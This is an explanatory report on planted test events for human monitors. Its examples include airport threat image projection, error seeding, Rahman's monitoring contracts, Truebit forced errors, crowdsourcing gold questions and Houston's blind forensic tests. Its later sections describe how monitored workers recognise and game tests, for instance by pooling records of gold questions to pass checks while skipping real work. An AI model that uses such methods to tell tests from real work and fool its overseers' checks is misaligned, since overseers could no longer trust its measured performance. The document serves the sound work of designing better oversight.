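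Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of finding the hidden object in a covert test. (The article's text gives 1.48, but 1.46 matches its other figures.) If an average screener passes a covert test 79 percent of the time, this odds ratio implies a pass rate of about 85 percent for a screener whose TIP hit rate is one standard deviation above average and 72 percent for one equally far below. This difference is useful, but the difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the easiest.

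Buser and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitroff and colleagues from 2017, who found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another. TIP could be valid even if the correlation is weak, because covert tests are a poor measure of an individual. Screeners at the European airport had an average of only 2.5 covert tests each.

Covert tests can also make screeners look better than they are. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. TSA officials told GAO that airports had trouble keeping the local tests secret. One smaller airport struggled to find staff the screeners wouldn't recognise.

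Buser and colleagues found higher hit rates on test images than in covert tests, and warned against expecting a screener who finds 90 percent of test images to find 90 percent of real threats. Scores on test images are therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons they miss.

### Why a hit rate needs a false-alarm rate

Screeners can raise their hit rate from about 80 to 90 percent just by rejecting more bags, which a manager who sees only hit rates could mistake for better detection. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners judged 128 bags, half of which contained a threat. For half of the bags, the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the rest, they were told to pass a bag only if they could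 recognise every object in it as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for threats they knew from training rose from 79 to 90 percent, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9 to 25 percent. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the threats, so the extra hits apparently came from a more lenient criterion for rejecting bags and not from better searching.

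The screeners' d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which is misleading in the other direction. The usual formula assumes that the bell curves for threats and harmless bags are equally wide. But some threats are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so the curve for threats is probably wider. An alternative measure allows for this:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the threat curve. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier studies, d_a was 2.03 under normal instructions and 2.08 under cautious ones, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at about 0.5. They recommend reporting d_a, calculated with that value, alongside d′.

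Ordinary cabin TIP records don't provide either measure, because they count false alarms together with finds of real weapons and other banned items. Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners raised alarms on 0 to 19 percent of bags without a test image, so two screeners with the same TIP score could perform very differently.

They suggest recording real finds separately, then adding them to the hits and subtracting them from the alarms. A simpler solution for hold baggage is to have the software insert stored images of bags known to be harmless and count how often screeners reject them. The system in their study used such images for half of its tests.

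### How many clean cases to include

Tests of review work also need harmless items. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to measure how well people can find errors without the automated checker they usually rely on, including in work involving AI. Testers plant known errors in some cases, mix these with cases verified as clean, and count both misses and false alarms.

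Gan and Gan use the example of a reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean cases, which gives a d′ of 1.645. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is approximately:

SE(d′) = √[H(1 − H) ÷ (E × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (C × f²)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, E is the number of error cases, and C is the number of clean cases; h and f are the heights of the standard bell curve at the z-scores of H and F. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, those limits correspond to catching 31 percent and 69 percent of errors.

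With 400 clean cases and the same 100 error cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. Adding the 300 extra cases to the errors instead would lower it only to 0.22. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because a 5 percent rate on 100 clean cases means only about five false alarms. This helps a tester who has to invent every error by hand, since clean cases don't require that work, although someone still has to check that they contain no errors.

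The same cases can show how well a reviewer uses an automated checker. The tester measures the reviewer alone, the checker alone, and the two together. If the reviewer and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up to the square of their combined d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach √(2.71 + 6.25), or about 2.99, enough to catch 91 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the measured d′ of the pair is lower, the two may be relying on the same evidence, or the reviewer may be deferring to the checker, which is a form of automation bias.

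These figures come from a mathematical model, not from tests of real reviewers, and the model assumes equally wide bell curves. That assumption failed for X-ray screeners. Gan and Gan tell testers to check it and to use a different measure if it doesn't hold. Testing with 100 cases of each kind is enough to distinguish Gan and Gan's example reviewer from one who catches 90 percent of errors, but not to detect the gradual loss of skill from one period to the next.

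### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with first suggesting this for computer programs. The method, called error seeding, resembles the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They release marked fish, catch a sample, and calculate the total from the share that is marked.

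Suppose a program contains N errors, including t planted ones. A reviewer finds s errors, of which c are planted. If all errors are equally easy to find, planted errors should make up about the same share of the reviewer's finds as of the whole program:

c ÷ s = t ÷ N, so N = s × t ÷ c

Subtracting the t planted errors from N leaves the natural ones. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones, then s is 45 and N is 45 × 20 ÷ 15, or 60. Of these, 40 are natural, so 10 natural errors remain undetected. A quicker way to get the same answer is to notice that the reviewer found 75 percent of the planted errors, so the 30 natural errors found are probably 75 percent of all the natural ones.

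The estimate is very imprecise. For 15 hits in 20, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate is 53 to 89 percent, which puts the number of remaining errors between 4 and 26. This range doesn't account for chance in finding the natural errors. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a university course page, gives a larger example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The estimated total is 300 natural faults, which leaves 81 to be found. The same method gives an interval of about 52 to 126 for the number remaining.

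A second reviewer can take the place of planted errors, so nobody has to insert errors and remove them later. The 1977 report attributes this version to M. Hyman. Two people check the same program independently, and the errors the first person finds serve as the planted ones. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 25, and 20 are on both lists, the program had about 30 × 25 ÷ 20 = 37.5 errors.

Both versions fail if some errors are harder to find than others. Two reviewers will tend to find the same easy errors, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. With planted errors, the result depends on how hard they are to find compared with the natural ones. Suppose the reviewer who found 75 percent of the planted errors found only 50 percent of the natural ones. The 30 natural errors found were then half of 60, so 30 remain, but the formula still gives 10. If natural errors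 were easier to find than planted ones, the estimate would be too high.

Airports would have this problem if they used TIP to estimate how many weapons get through. Suppose screeners find 90 percent of test images but 79 percent of real guns, the average for covert tests at the European airport. If they find 79 guns, the formula gives an estimate of about nine missed guns, but the true number is 21.

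The 1977 report proposes sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each category separately. Suppose half of the 20 planted errors were easy and half were hard, and the reviewer found all 10 easy ones and 5 hard ones. Of the 30 natural errors the reviewer found, 10 were easy and 20 were hard. The program then had about 10 easy natural errors and 40 hard ones, so about 20 remain, compared with 10 if the errors are not sorted. Sorting only helps if people can judge difficulty correctly, and the estimate will still miss natural errors so obscure that nobody thought of planting similar ones.

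*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested how difficult planted errors can be. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programs' natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find. Planted errors therefore don't have to be easy, but a designer can't assume that a particular set matches the natural ones in difficulty.

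### What the TSA did with its TIP records

A large organisation can overcome small samples by pooling its results, provided that it collects them. When GAO audited the TSA in 2016, staff at many airports still had to download TIP results from each X-ray machine by hand and upload them to a national database every month. GAO found that up to 14 percent of airports reported nothing in a given year, with the share peaking in fiscal year 2013. By 2014 all the largest airports were reporting, but gaps had become more common at the smallest ones. Other airports had submitted only part of their results, and TSA officials could not easily tell how much was missing. The TSA planned to make the machines upload their results automatically, but paused the plan for a security review after hackers broke into another federal agency.

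TSA headquarters used the results to maintain the image library, replacing images that almost everyone found and checking whether frequently missed ones were unrealistically hard. Because of the gaps in the data, it made these decisions with too little information from small airports. GAO also concluded that without complete data, the TSA could not be sure that screeners with low scores were getting their remedial training.

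The TSA agreed to collect complete data and analyse it nationally. In October 2016 it issued a directive and a handbook on TIP, and it began sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing data. GAO reports that when one region followed up on four such airports, three supplied their results and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any.

In July 2017 the TSA reported that its national analysis of several months of data had found TIP an effective tool for vigilance but no help in designing training, because the software inserts threats into passengers' bags at random. Little can be concluded from a single miss, since the bag may have been cluttered, but random differences between bags largely cancel out over many thousands of tests, so national averages can still be useful. If screeners across the country missed one type of bomb twice as often as another, course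 planners should know. GAO nevertheless closed the recommendation as implemented, because the TSA had carried out the analysis.

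## How test events give monitors a reason to check

If real errors are rare and nobody hears about the ones a monitor misses, a monitor who approves everything unread looks as good as one who checks every item, and does less work. The employer can use planted errors to tell the two apart, and so give monitors a reason to check.

### When checking pays

Suppose that checking an item costs the monitor c in time and effort, and a share q of the items contain a planted error. A monitor who checks finds a planted error with probability h, and each missed one brings a penalty L, such as a fine or a lost bonus. Someone who never checks loses q × L per item on average. Someone who always checks pays c per item and still misses a few planted errors, at an average cost of q × (1 − h) × L. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when:

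q × h × L > c

If c is $1, q is 2 percent and h is 0.9, the penalty must exceed 1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about $56. A bonus for each planted error found has the same effect, so the employer can split the $56 between a bonus and a penalty.

| Share of items with a planted error | Smallest penalty if h = 0.9 | Smallest penalty if h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,111 | $1,667 |
| 1% | $111 | $167 |
| 2% | $56 | $83 |
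| 4% | $28 | $42 |

Without planted errors, the penalty would have to be far larger to make checking worthwhile. It would need to be about $111,000 if one item in 10,000 contained a real error and the employer eventually learned of one miss in ten.

This condition isn't enough on its own, because a monitor can also avoid the penalty for misses by reporting every item without looking. False alarms therefore need a penalty too. With a $100 penalty for misses, checking costs the monitor an average of $1.20 per item, including penalties for the occasional missed plant. If careful checks hardly ever end in a false alarm, a penalty of $1.25 per false alarm is just enough to make blind reporting cost more than checking.

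### Rahman's contract for monitors

Economists call this problem "who monitors the monitor." Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that solves it. A 2010 version of the article introduces the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can do that without counting too, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count.

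In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob then has to count to know which answer will earn his wage. If Ann takes money on 2 percent of nights, Bob could always report that the till was correct and still collect his wage 98 percent of the time. If he values the effort of counting at $1, his wage must therefore exceed $50 to make counting worthwhile. Reporting a mismatch every night would earn him even less, because he would be paid on only 2 percent of nights.

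The full model has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, and effort costs each of them $1. If Friday were expected to work every day, Robinson could skip checking and report that Friday had worked, and Friday would then have no reason to work. So the owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Robinson earns money only when his report matches the secret instruction.

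If the owner asks Friday to shirk 2 percent of the time, Robinson gets about $1.02 under Rahman's formula for correctly reporting work and $50 for correctly reporting shirking. He would earn $1 on average by guessing "work" every time, and the same by always guessing "shirking." Watching Friday earns him $2 on average, and the extra dollar exactly covers his effort, so slightly higher payments make watching the better choice. Friday gets paid for his work only when Robinson confirms it.

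Robinson doesn't have to watch every day either. If he watches one day in ten, Friday must receive $10 for each day of confirmed work to make up for the days when nobody looks. Both payments grow without limit as tests and checks become rarer, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may be capped. The owner also loses the work that Friday doesn't do during tests. Rahman suggests replacing shirking with something harmless that Robinson could notice only by watching, such as changing the colour of Friday's socks. A fake bomb that exists only in an X-ray image is similarly harmless.

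Rahman proves that the owner needs tests only for shortcuts that would sometimes change what Robinson reports. If Robinson would report the same thing with a shortcut as without it, whatever Friday does, he still catches Friday shirking. He might, for example, watch through a window instead of walking across the yard.

### Secrecy, collusion and real errors

The contract depends on Robinson not knowing Friday's instructions. If Friday tells him, both can collect their money without any effort. Rahman points out that they could also ignore such tips, and gives a version of the payments under which Friday has no reason to tip Robinson off honestly. But no version for two people can stop Robinson from buying the information. With a second worker, Rahman argues, the owner can design payments that withstand collusion. If software plants the errors, there is no worker to tip off the monitor, though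 the people who run the software may still know what it plants.

The owner must also be honest. Ann could save a night's wages by lying about whether she took the money, so Rahman's main model assumes that the instructions can be verified afterwards. An automatic log of each test could make this possible. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls Rahman's method ingenious but vulnerable to corruption between the owner and the worker.

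If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting the mismatch. This doesn't happen in the theory, because workers who expect to be caught behave as instructed. An employer who expects real errors has to investigate a report of a mismatch she didn't create before treating it as a false alarm.

### Truebit's forced errors

Computer scientists found the same problem in blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. On Ethereum, computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the other miners were supposed to check the new block but received nothing for doing so. A miner who checked it risked falling behind in the race for the next block, while one who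 skipped the check risked building on an invalid block. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system for computations too large for every miner to repeat. A participant called the solver does the computation, and others called verifiers may check it. Paying verifiers for every check would attract people who only pretended to check, so Truebit pays a bounty for finding errors instead. Because nobody would check for a bounty if there were no errors to find, Truebit also forces solvers to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks.

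The solver prepares a correct and an incorrect answer and publishes a digital fingerprint of each, which prevents later changes without revealing the answers. The system then combines the solver's secret random number with data that nobody could have known in advance, and the result determines which answer the solver must submit. Verifiers have to decide whether to challenge the submitted answer before they learn whether the solver was forced to submit the incorrect one. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and one who challenges a correct answer loses a deposit.

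After a challenge, the solver must reveal the other answer, so the customer still gets the correct result. Solvers can win the jackpot by challenging their own forced errors, so they have a reason to expose one that everyone else has missed. Most planted errors in human work have no similar safeguard against going uncorrected.

If a check costs $1, a verifier working alone needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected the system to need a tax of five to fifty times the cost of the computation, partly because several verifiers should check each task. The total jackpot also has to halve with each additional challenger, to stop one person from claiming several shares under different names.

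Monitors should be unable to recognise the items that are certain not to be tests, as well as the tests themselves. If a solver reveals the secret number early, verifiers can work out that an answer is not a forced error. They then have little to gain from checking it, and a false answer can go undetected. To prevent this, a later version of the design discards the answer, takes the solver's deposit and gives half to whoever reported the leak.

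### Attention tests for validators

Later researchers studied optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there. The results stand unless a checker, called a validator, challenges them within a set period. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate that checking pays when the share of false results exceeds:

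cost of checking ÷ (reward for catching a false result + loss from missing one)

This is the earlier condition, but it assumes perfect detection and adds a reward to the penalty. In their example, a check costs $1, the reward is $1 million and the penalty is $100,000, so one false result in 1.1 million is enough to justify checking.

Without planted errors, however, a larger reward can reduce checking. The reward comes out of the cheater's deposit, so raising it discourages cheating and leaves less for validators to find. If a successful theft is worth $1 billion, a single validator in the model checks 99.9 percent of results when the reward is $1 million, but only 91 percent when it is $100 million. The paper notes that validators would always check if the system's designer posted enough false results. Unlike a thief, who stops cheating when it no longer pays, the designer can keep planting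 errors however careful the validators become.

Mamageishvili and Felten then propose a test that doesn't involve an error. For a small, random share of results, a validator must post a response or lose a deposit. Validators can tell whether a result requires a response only by doing the computation, so they can't wait to be asked before doing it.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a simpler attention test that publicly names one validator at random. That validator must quickly supply two numbers that combine to give the posted result, and someone who has done the computation will know them. With N validators, attention pays if:

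cost of checking ≤ (chance of a test ÷ N) × penalty

Lee assumes that running a validator costs $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, only 0.28 percent of periods need a test, so each validator is tested about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, which matches a cost of $200 a month.) Because validators can tell when they are being tested, the deadline must be too short for a lazy validator to catch up after being named.

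An attention test proves that a validator has done the computation, and Lee assumes that any validator who has done it will notice a false result. This assumption is reasonable for software, which only has to compare two numbers, but a person can read a whole document, answer a question about it and still overlook an error in it.

### How well the theory fits people

In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre employees during their normal work. A significant fraction behaved roughly as the theory predicts, like "rational cheaters" who cheat when it pays, but many others did not respond to changes in the monitoring rate. Attitudes to the employer explained some of the difference. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, callers with below-median attitude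 scores logged 79 percent more bad calls. The threat of a penalty adds little for people who would check anyway.

Better evidence on monitors themselves comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions. The repeated measurements served as test events by giving the researchers a right answer to compare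 with the auditor's. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the checks achieved by themselves.

A tired monitor misses signals without meaning to, while the call-centre employees and the auditors could choose to be honest. Suppose two people check 500 items a week with equal effort, and ten items contain a planted error. One finds 90 percent of the planted errors and the other, whose attention often lapses, finds 60 percent. If each missed error carries a $56 penalty, the first loses about $56 a week and the second about $224. For the second person, checking an item saves only 67 cents in penalties for each dollar of effort, so they would be better off not checking at all. A penalty can therefore discourage the people who most need help. Feedback may help them more, since it greatly improved detection in Wilkinson's experiment. Money can also lose its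 effect quickly, as it did for Bergum and Lehr's trainees.

Large penalties for misses also encourage over-reporting. A monitor who has checked an item and is still unsure will do best to report it if the probability of a planted error exceeds:

penalty for a false alarm ÷ (penalty for a false alarm + penalty for a miss)

With penalties of $1.25 for a false alarm and $100 for a miss, that threshold is 1.2 percent, so the monitor should report even items that are almost certainly fine. Raising the false-alarm penalty to $25 moves the threshold to 20 percent but leads to more misses. Many employers penalise only misses, so monitors lose nothing by reporting every doubtful item.

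Strulovici analyses a more extreme form of over-reporting, in which monitors accuse people without investigating. In the model, each monitor checks the previous one's accusation and can take a bribe to keep quiet. To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person would avoid. But large rewards also tempt monitors to accuse people without investigating. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail, honest monitoring is impossible unless rewards can grow without limit. The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and the call-centre results suggest this is too pessimistic. Test events also avoid the need for a long chain of monitors, because the employer already knows the right answer.

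Finally, the incentive covers only the kinds of error that the employer plants. Suppose a reviewer is meant to check both the figures and the sources in a document, and each check takes effort. If every planted error is a wrong figure, checking the sources never prevents a penalty, and a reviewer who cares only about penalties will stop doing it. Rahman's theory implies the same, since a test could reveal that the reviewer skipped the sources, but none does. The employer has to plant false sources too, and the penalty for missing one must be large enough to justify the effort of finding it. Truebit similarly offers larger jackpots for harder tasks, so that verifiers don't check only the easy ones.

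## How operators recognise and game test events

Monitors who can tell test events from ordinary work can get good scores without doing the work. Suppose one screener examines every bag carefully and finds 80 percent of all threats, real or fake. Another recognises three-quarters of the fakes by some flaw in the image, only glances at everything else, and finds 30 percent of the threats that lack the flaw. If r is the share of tests a person recognises and d is the share of other threats they find, their score is:

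score = r + (1 − r) × d

The careful screener scores 80 percent on the tests. The one who looks for flaws in the test items scores 82.5 percent (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3) but misses 70 percent of real weapons. Feedback would make this worse, because each confirmed hit would reward the search for flaws. Penalising missed tests wouldn't help either, because it gives people no reason to check an item that obviously isn't a test.

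Recognising a test can distort its results even if nobody cheats, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared test samples and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories reported false positives and false negatives more often on the disguised samples.

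### Flaws in airport test images

An ethnographer who studied airport security reported that screeners recognised some fake threats because the images looked artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) measured how common such images are. The researchers first interviewed nine screeners, five of whom said that the software sometimes put the threat in an unrealistic position. Few had noticed wrong colours or sizes, and nobody had noticed a sound or a delay when a test image appeared. Four mentioned a different problem, that the threat often lay where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

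The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 test images from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. At least 12 people rated each image on seven-point scales, and an artefact counted as present if the average rating rounded to five or more. The ratings covered two main artefacts. In a placement artefact, the threat is in an unlikely position and may seem to pass through a solid object. In an alignment artefact, the threat lies at an odd angle to the things around it.

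| | All test images | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artefact | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Alignment artefact | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| At least one artefact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Artefact or unrealistic scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

A full bag has many overlapping layers, so a threat can plausibly lie between them at almost any angle. A tray with a jacket and some keys has few places where a bomb would look natural, and few attackers would hide one there.

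Screeners at work probably recognise far fewer than 34 percent of test images by their flaws. The raters had an hour's introduction to artefacts, could take their time, and knew that every image contained a fake. When asked whether an image looked artificial overall, they said yes for only 14 percent. Even if screeners recognised all 34 percent and found 80 percent of the other threats, they would score about 87 percent, only seven points above their true detection rate.

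### How much the flaws help screeners

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether the flaws make threats easier to find. They showed the same images to 83 professional screeners who had not taken part in the earlier rating study. Each screener judged 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat. The researchers then calculated a miss rate for every test image, based on at least 20 screeners.

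The analysis of miss rates used a path model, a set of regression equations that follows an assumed chain of causes. In this model, for example, a crowded bag puts more objects in front of the threat, which makes the threat harder to find. The model expresses each effect in standard deviations so that different influences can be compared.

| Image characteristic | Effect on the miss rate | 95% interval |
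|---|---|---|
| Threat is hard to recognise from its angle | +0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Other objects overlap the threat | +0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Alignment artefact | −0.16 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Placement artefact | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

Misaligned threats were easier to find, but odd placement made no detectable difference. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an object at an unusual angle draws attention before the screener knows what it is. A screener can notice odd placement, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, only after seeing the bomb.

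According to the model, screeners would miss 6.5 percentage points more of the misaligned threats if the software had aligned them properly. Only about one test image in six has this flaw, so the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The choice of bags matters much more, because the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left out low-complexity images. An attacker would presumably choose a crowded bag, so test scores overstate how often screeners detect real threats mainly because many tests are too easy.

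Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mostly search for threats, not artefacts. They point out that screeners at this airport found 88 percent of test images, which would be impossible if they relied only on artefacts that appear in one image out of six. This is convincing for screeners as a group, but the average could hide a few who rely heavily on artefacts. The experiment used images from conventional machines that show a bag from one angle, so the results may differ for three-dimensional scanners.

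### Gold questions in paid data labelling

Operators can recognise a test event even when the event itself has no flaw. If the library of test images is small, they remember images they have seen before. If tests come at regular intervals, they know when to concentrate. Colleagues may also warn each other that a covert tester is on the way. The best evidence on repetition and shared information comes from online work.

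Companies pay large numbers of people online to label data, often for training AI systems. To check the quality of the labels, they mix in gold questions, for which they already know the correct answers. On the labelling platform Figure Eight, workers by default start with a quiz of ten gold questions, and every later page of ten questions contains one more. Workers count as trusted if they have answered at least four gold questions and got at least 70 percent of them right. Experts usually have to supply the answers, which is expensive, so each job shows the same small set of gold questions to many workers, though no worker sees the same one twice.

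In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that workers who pool information can exploit this repetition. Suppose a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary ones, and each ordinary question goes to three workers. If each worker takes the quiz and then completes three pages, the job needs about 222 workers, who see gold questions about 2,900 times in total. Each gold question therefore appears about 29 times, and each ordinary question three times. A single worker can't notice this difference, but workers who kept a shared record would see it. To make gold questions appear as seldom as ordinary ones, the employer would need about 960 of them.

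Checco and colleagues used records from two real labelling jobs to simulate all the workers pooling their information and answering only the questions they had identified as probable tests, or "gold questions". In versions of the first job with few gold questions or few answers per ordinary question, the time spent on each page eventually fell to about a fifth of what it had been. In the second job, it fell by about half. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70 percent in both, so the typical worker would have passed while leaving much of the work undone. However, the method depends on wide participation, and if only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved almost no time.

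Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones in a live experiment by Checco and colleagues. The 244 workers, from 46 countries, judged whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some had software that marked every gold question, and others had software that missed a third of them and gave an uncertain result for another third. A control group had no such software.

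Workers with the perfect software spent more time on the marked questions, but their total time per page did not change significantly. Their accuracy per page was 87 percent, compared with 79 percent in the control group. After the first three pages, they got 92 percent of the unmarked questions right, compared with 64 percent in the control group. The researchers suggest that people worked better because they no longer had to worry about hidden tests. Workers with the unreliable software did no better or worse than the control group.

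The experiment is weak evidence that recognisable tests are harmless. The improvement on unmarked questions depends on very few people, because the average worker gave only about six answers, little more than one five-question page. The employer had also supplied the software, and the workers knew they were in an experiment. People who secretly shared such information to save time might behave differently.

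Online surveys have a similar problem. Researchers often add attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who aren't reading. *Attention Please*, by Pei, Mayer and colleagues, reports that software can answer these checks automatically.

### Blind cases in Houston's crime laboratory

Most forensic laboratories test their analysts only with cases the analysts know are tests. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began adding blind tests, disguised as real cases, to its normal workload. A separate quality division invents a suspect and an offence, prepares the evidence, and submits it through the police property room. By 2018 the center aimed for blind tests to equal 5 percent of the cases each section completed in a month.

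Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory had completed 901 of these tests by the end of 2018. In 40 of them, firearms examiners knew they were being tested. Analysts identified 51 of the other 861, or about 6 percent, as tests.

| Type of work | Completed | Spotted | Share spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
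| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Examiners often recognised the tests from clues outside the evidence. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and several blood kits in one batch had consecutive case numbers. Two neighbouring drug analysts noticed that their samples gave almost identical results. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it.

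The quality division responded by writing less neatly, copying police packaging more closely and giving similar drug samples to analysts who didn't sit next to each other. It also replaced purchased drugs, which didn't look like the street drugs common in Houston, with drugs the police were about to destroy. A new computer system hid the origin of test cases from everyone outside the division. Some officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division told them about each test so that they wouldn't reveal it by saying they didn't know about the case.

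An analyst who could phone the officer who requested the work might discover that the case is a test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the laboratory's case managers, who act as intermediaries between analysts and the people requesting forensic work, as a precondition for blind testing.

The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain what they noticed, which helps the quality division improve later tests. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also made analysts extremely aware of the programme. If the card were worth $5, guessing would make money on average whenever the chance of being right exceeded one in six, so analysts might spend time looking for signs of a test instead of examining the evidence.

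### When a recognised test makes people more cautious

Airport screeners who recognise a fake bomb will report it, but a firearms examiner who recognises a test may avoid giving a definite answer. Examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and can call a comparison inconclusive. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that Houston's examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 blind cases. However, the examiners called 40 percent of the comparisons inconclusive, although the true answer was always either a match or an exclusion. The laboratory does not count inconclusive answers as errors. If it did, the examiners' success rate would drop from 100 to 60 percent.

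Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of the Houston tests by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues. They concluded that examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to call a comparison inconclusive when they had recognised the test. An inconclusive answer can't be marked wrong, so it is the safest choice for an examiner who knows that a supervisor has the correct answer.

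This finding is uncertain. Only three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The tests that examiners recognise may also be easier or harder than the rest. Still, people can show this kind of caution on any test that allows them to answer "not sure". An employer can guard against it by counting such answers separately and checking whether they are more common on tests than in ordinary work.

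### Making test events harder to recognise

A larger library reduces repetition but can be expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of a labelling job. Showing the least-used gold questions first adds no cost, but it made no significant difference in their simulation. They expect keeping the same workers for longer to help more, because each new worker's quiz exposes ten more gold questions. They expect the same of software that generates new questions each time. EU and UK rules on the size and renewal of airport image libraries make sense because they limit repetition, but no published study appears to have measured how much they reduce recognition.

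Airports could also favour more complex bag images when inserting test threats. Only 6 percent of test images with at least medium complexity contained artefacts, compared with 24 percent of all test images. Software could estimate complexity from the X-ray and insert fewer threats into simple images. It should still insert some, because otherwise screeners would learn that a tray of loose items never contains a test. Where an airport uses whole-bag images, staff can remove any that look wrong before they are used. These changes should make the tests more realistic, but nobody has shown that they improve the detection of real weapons.

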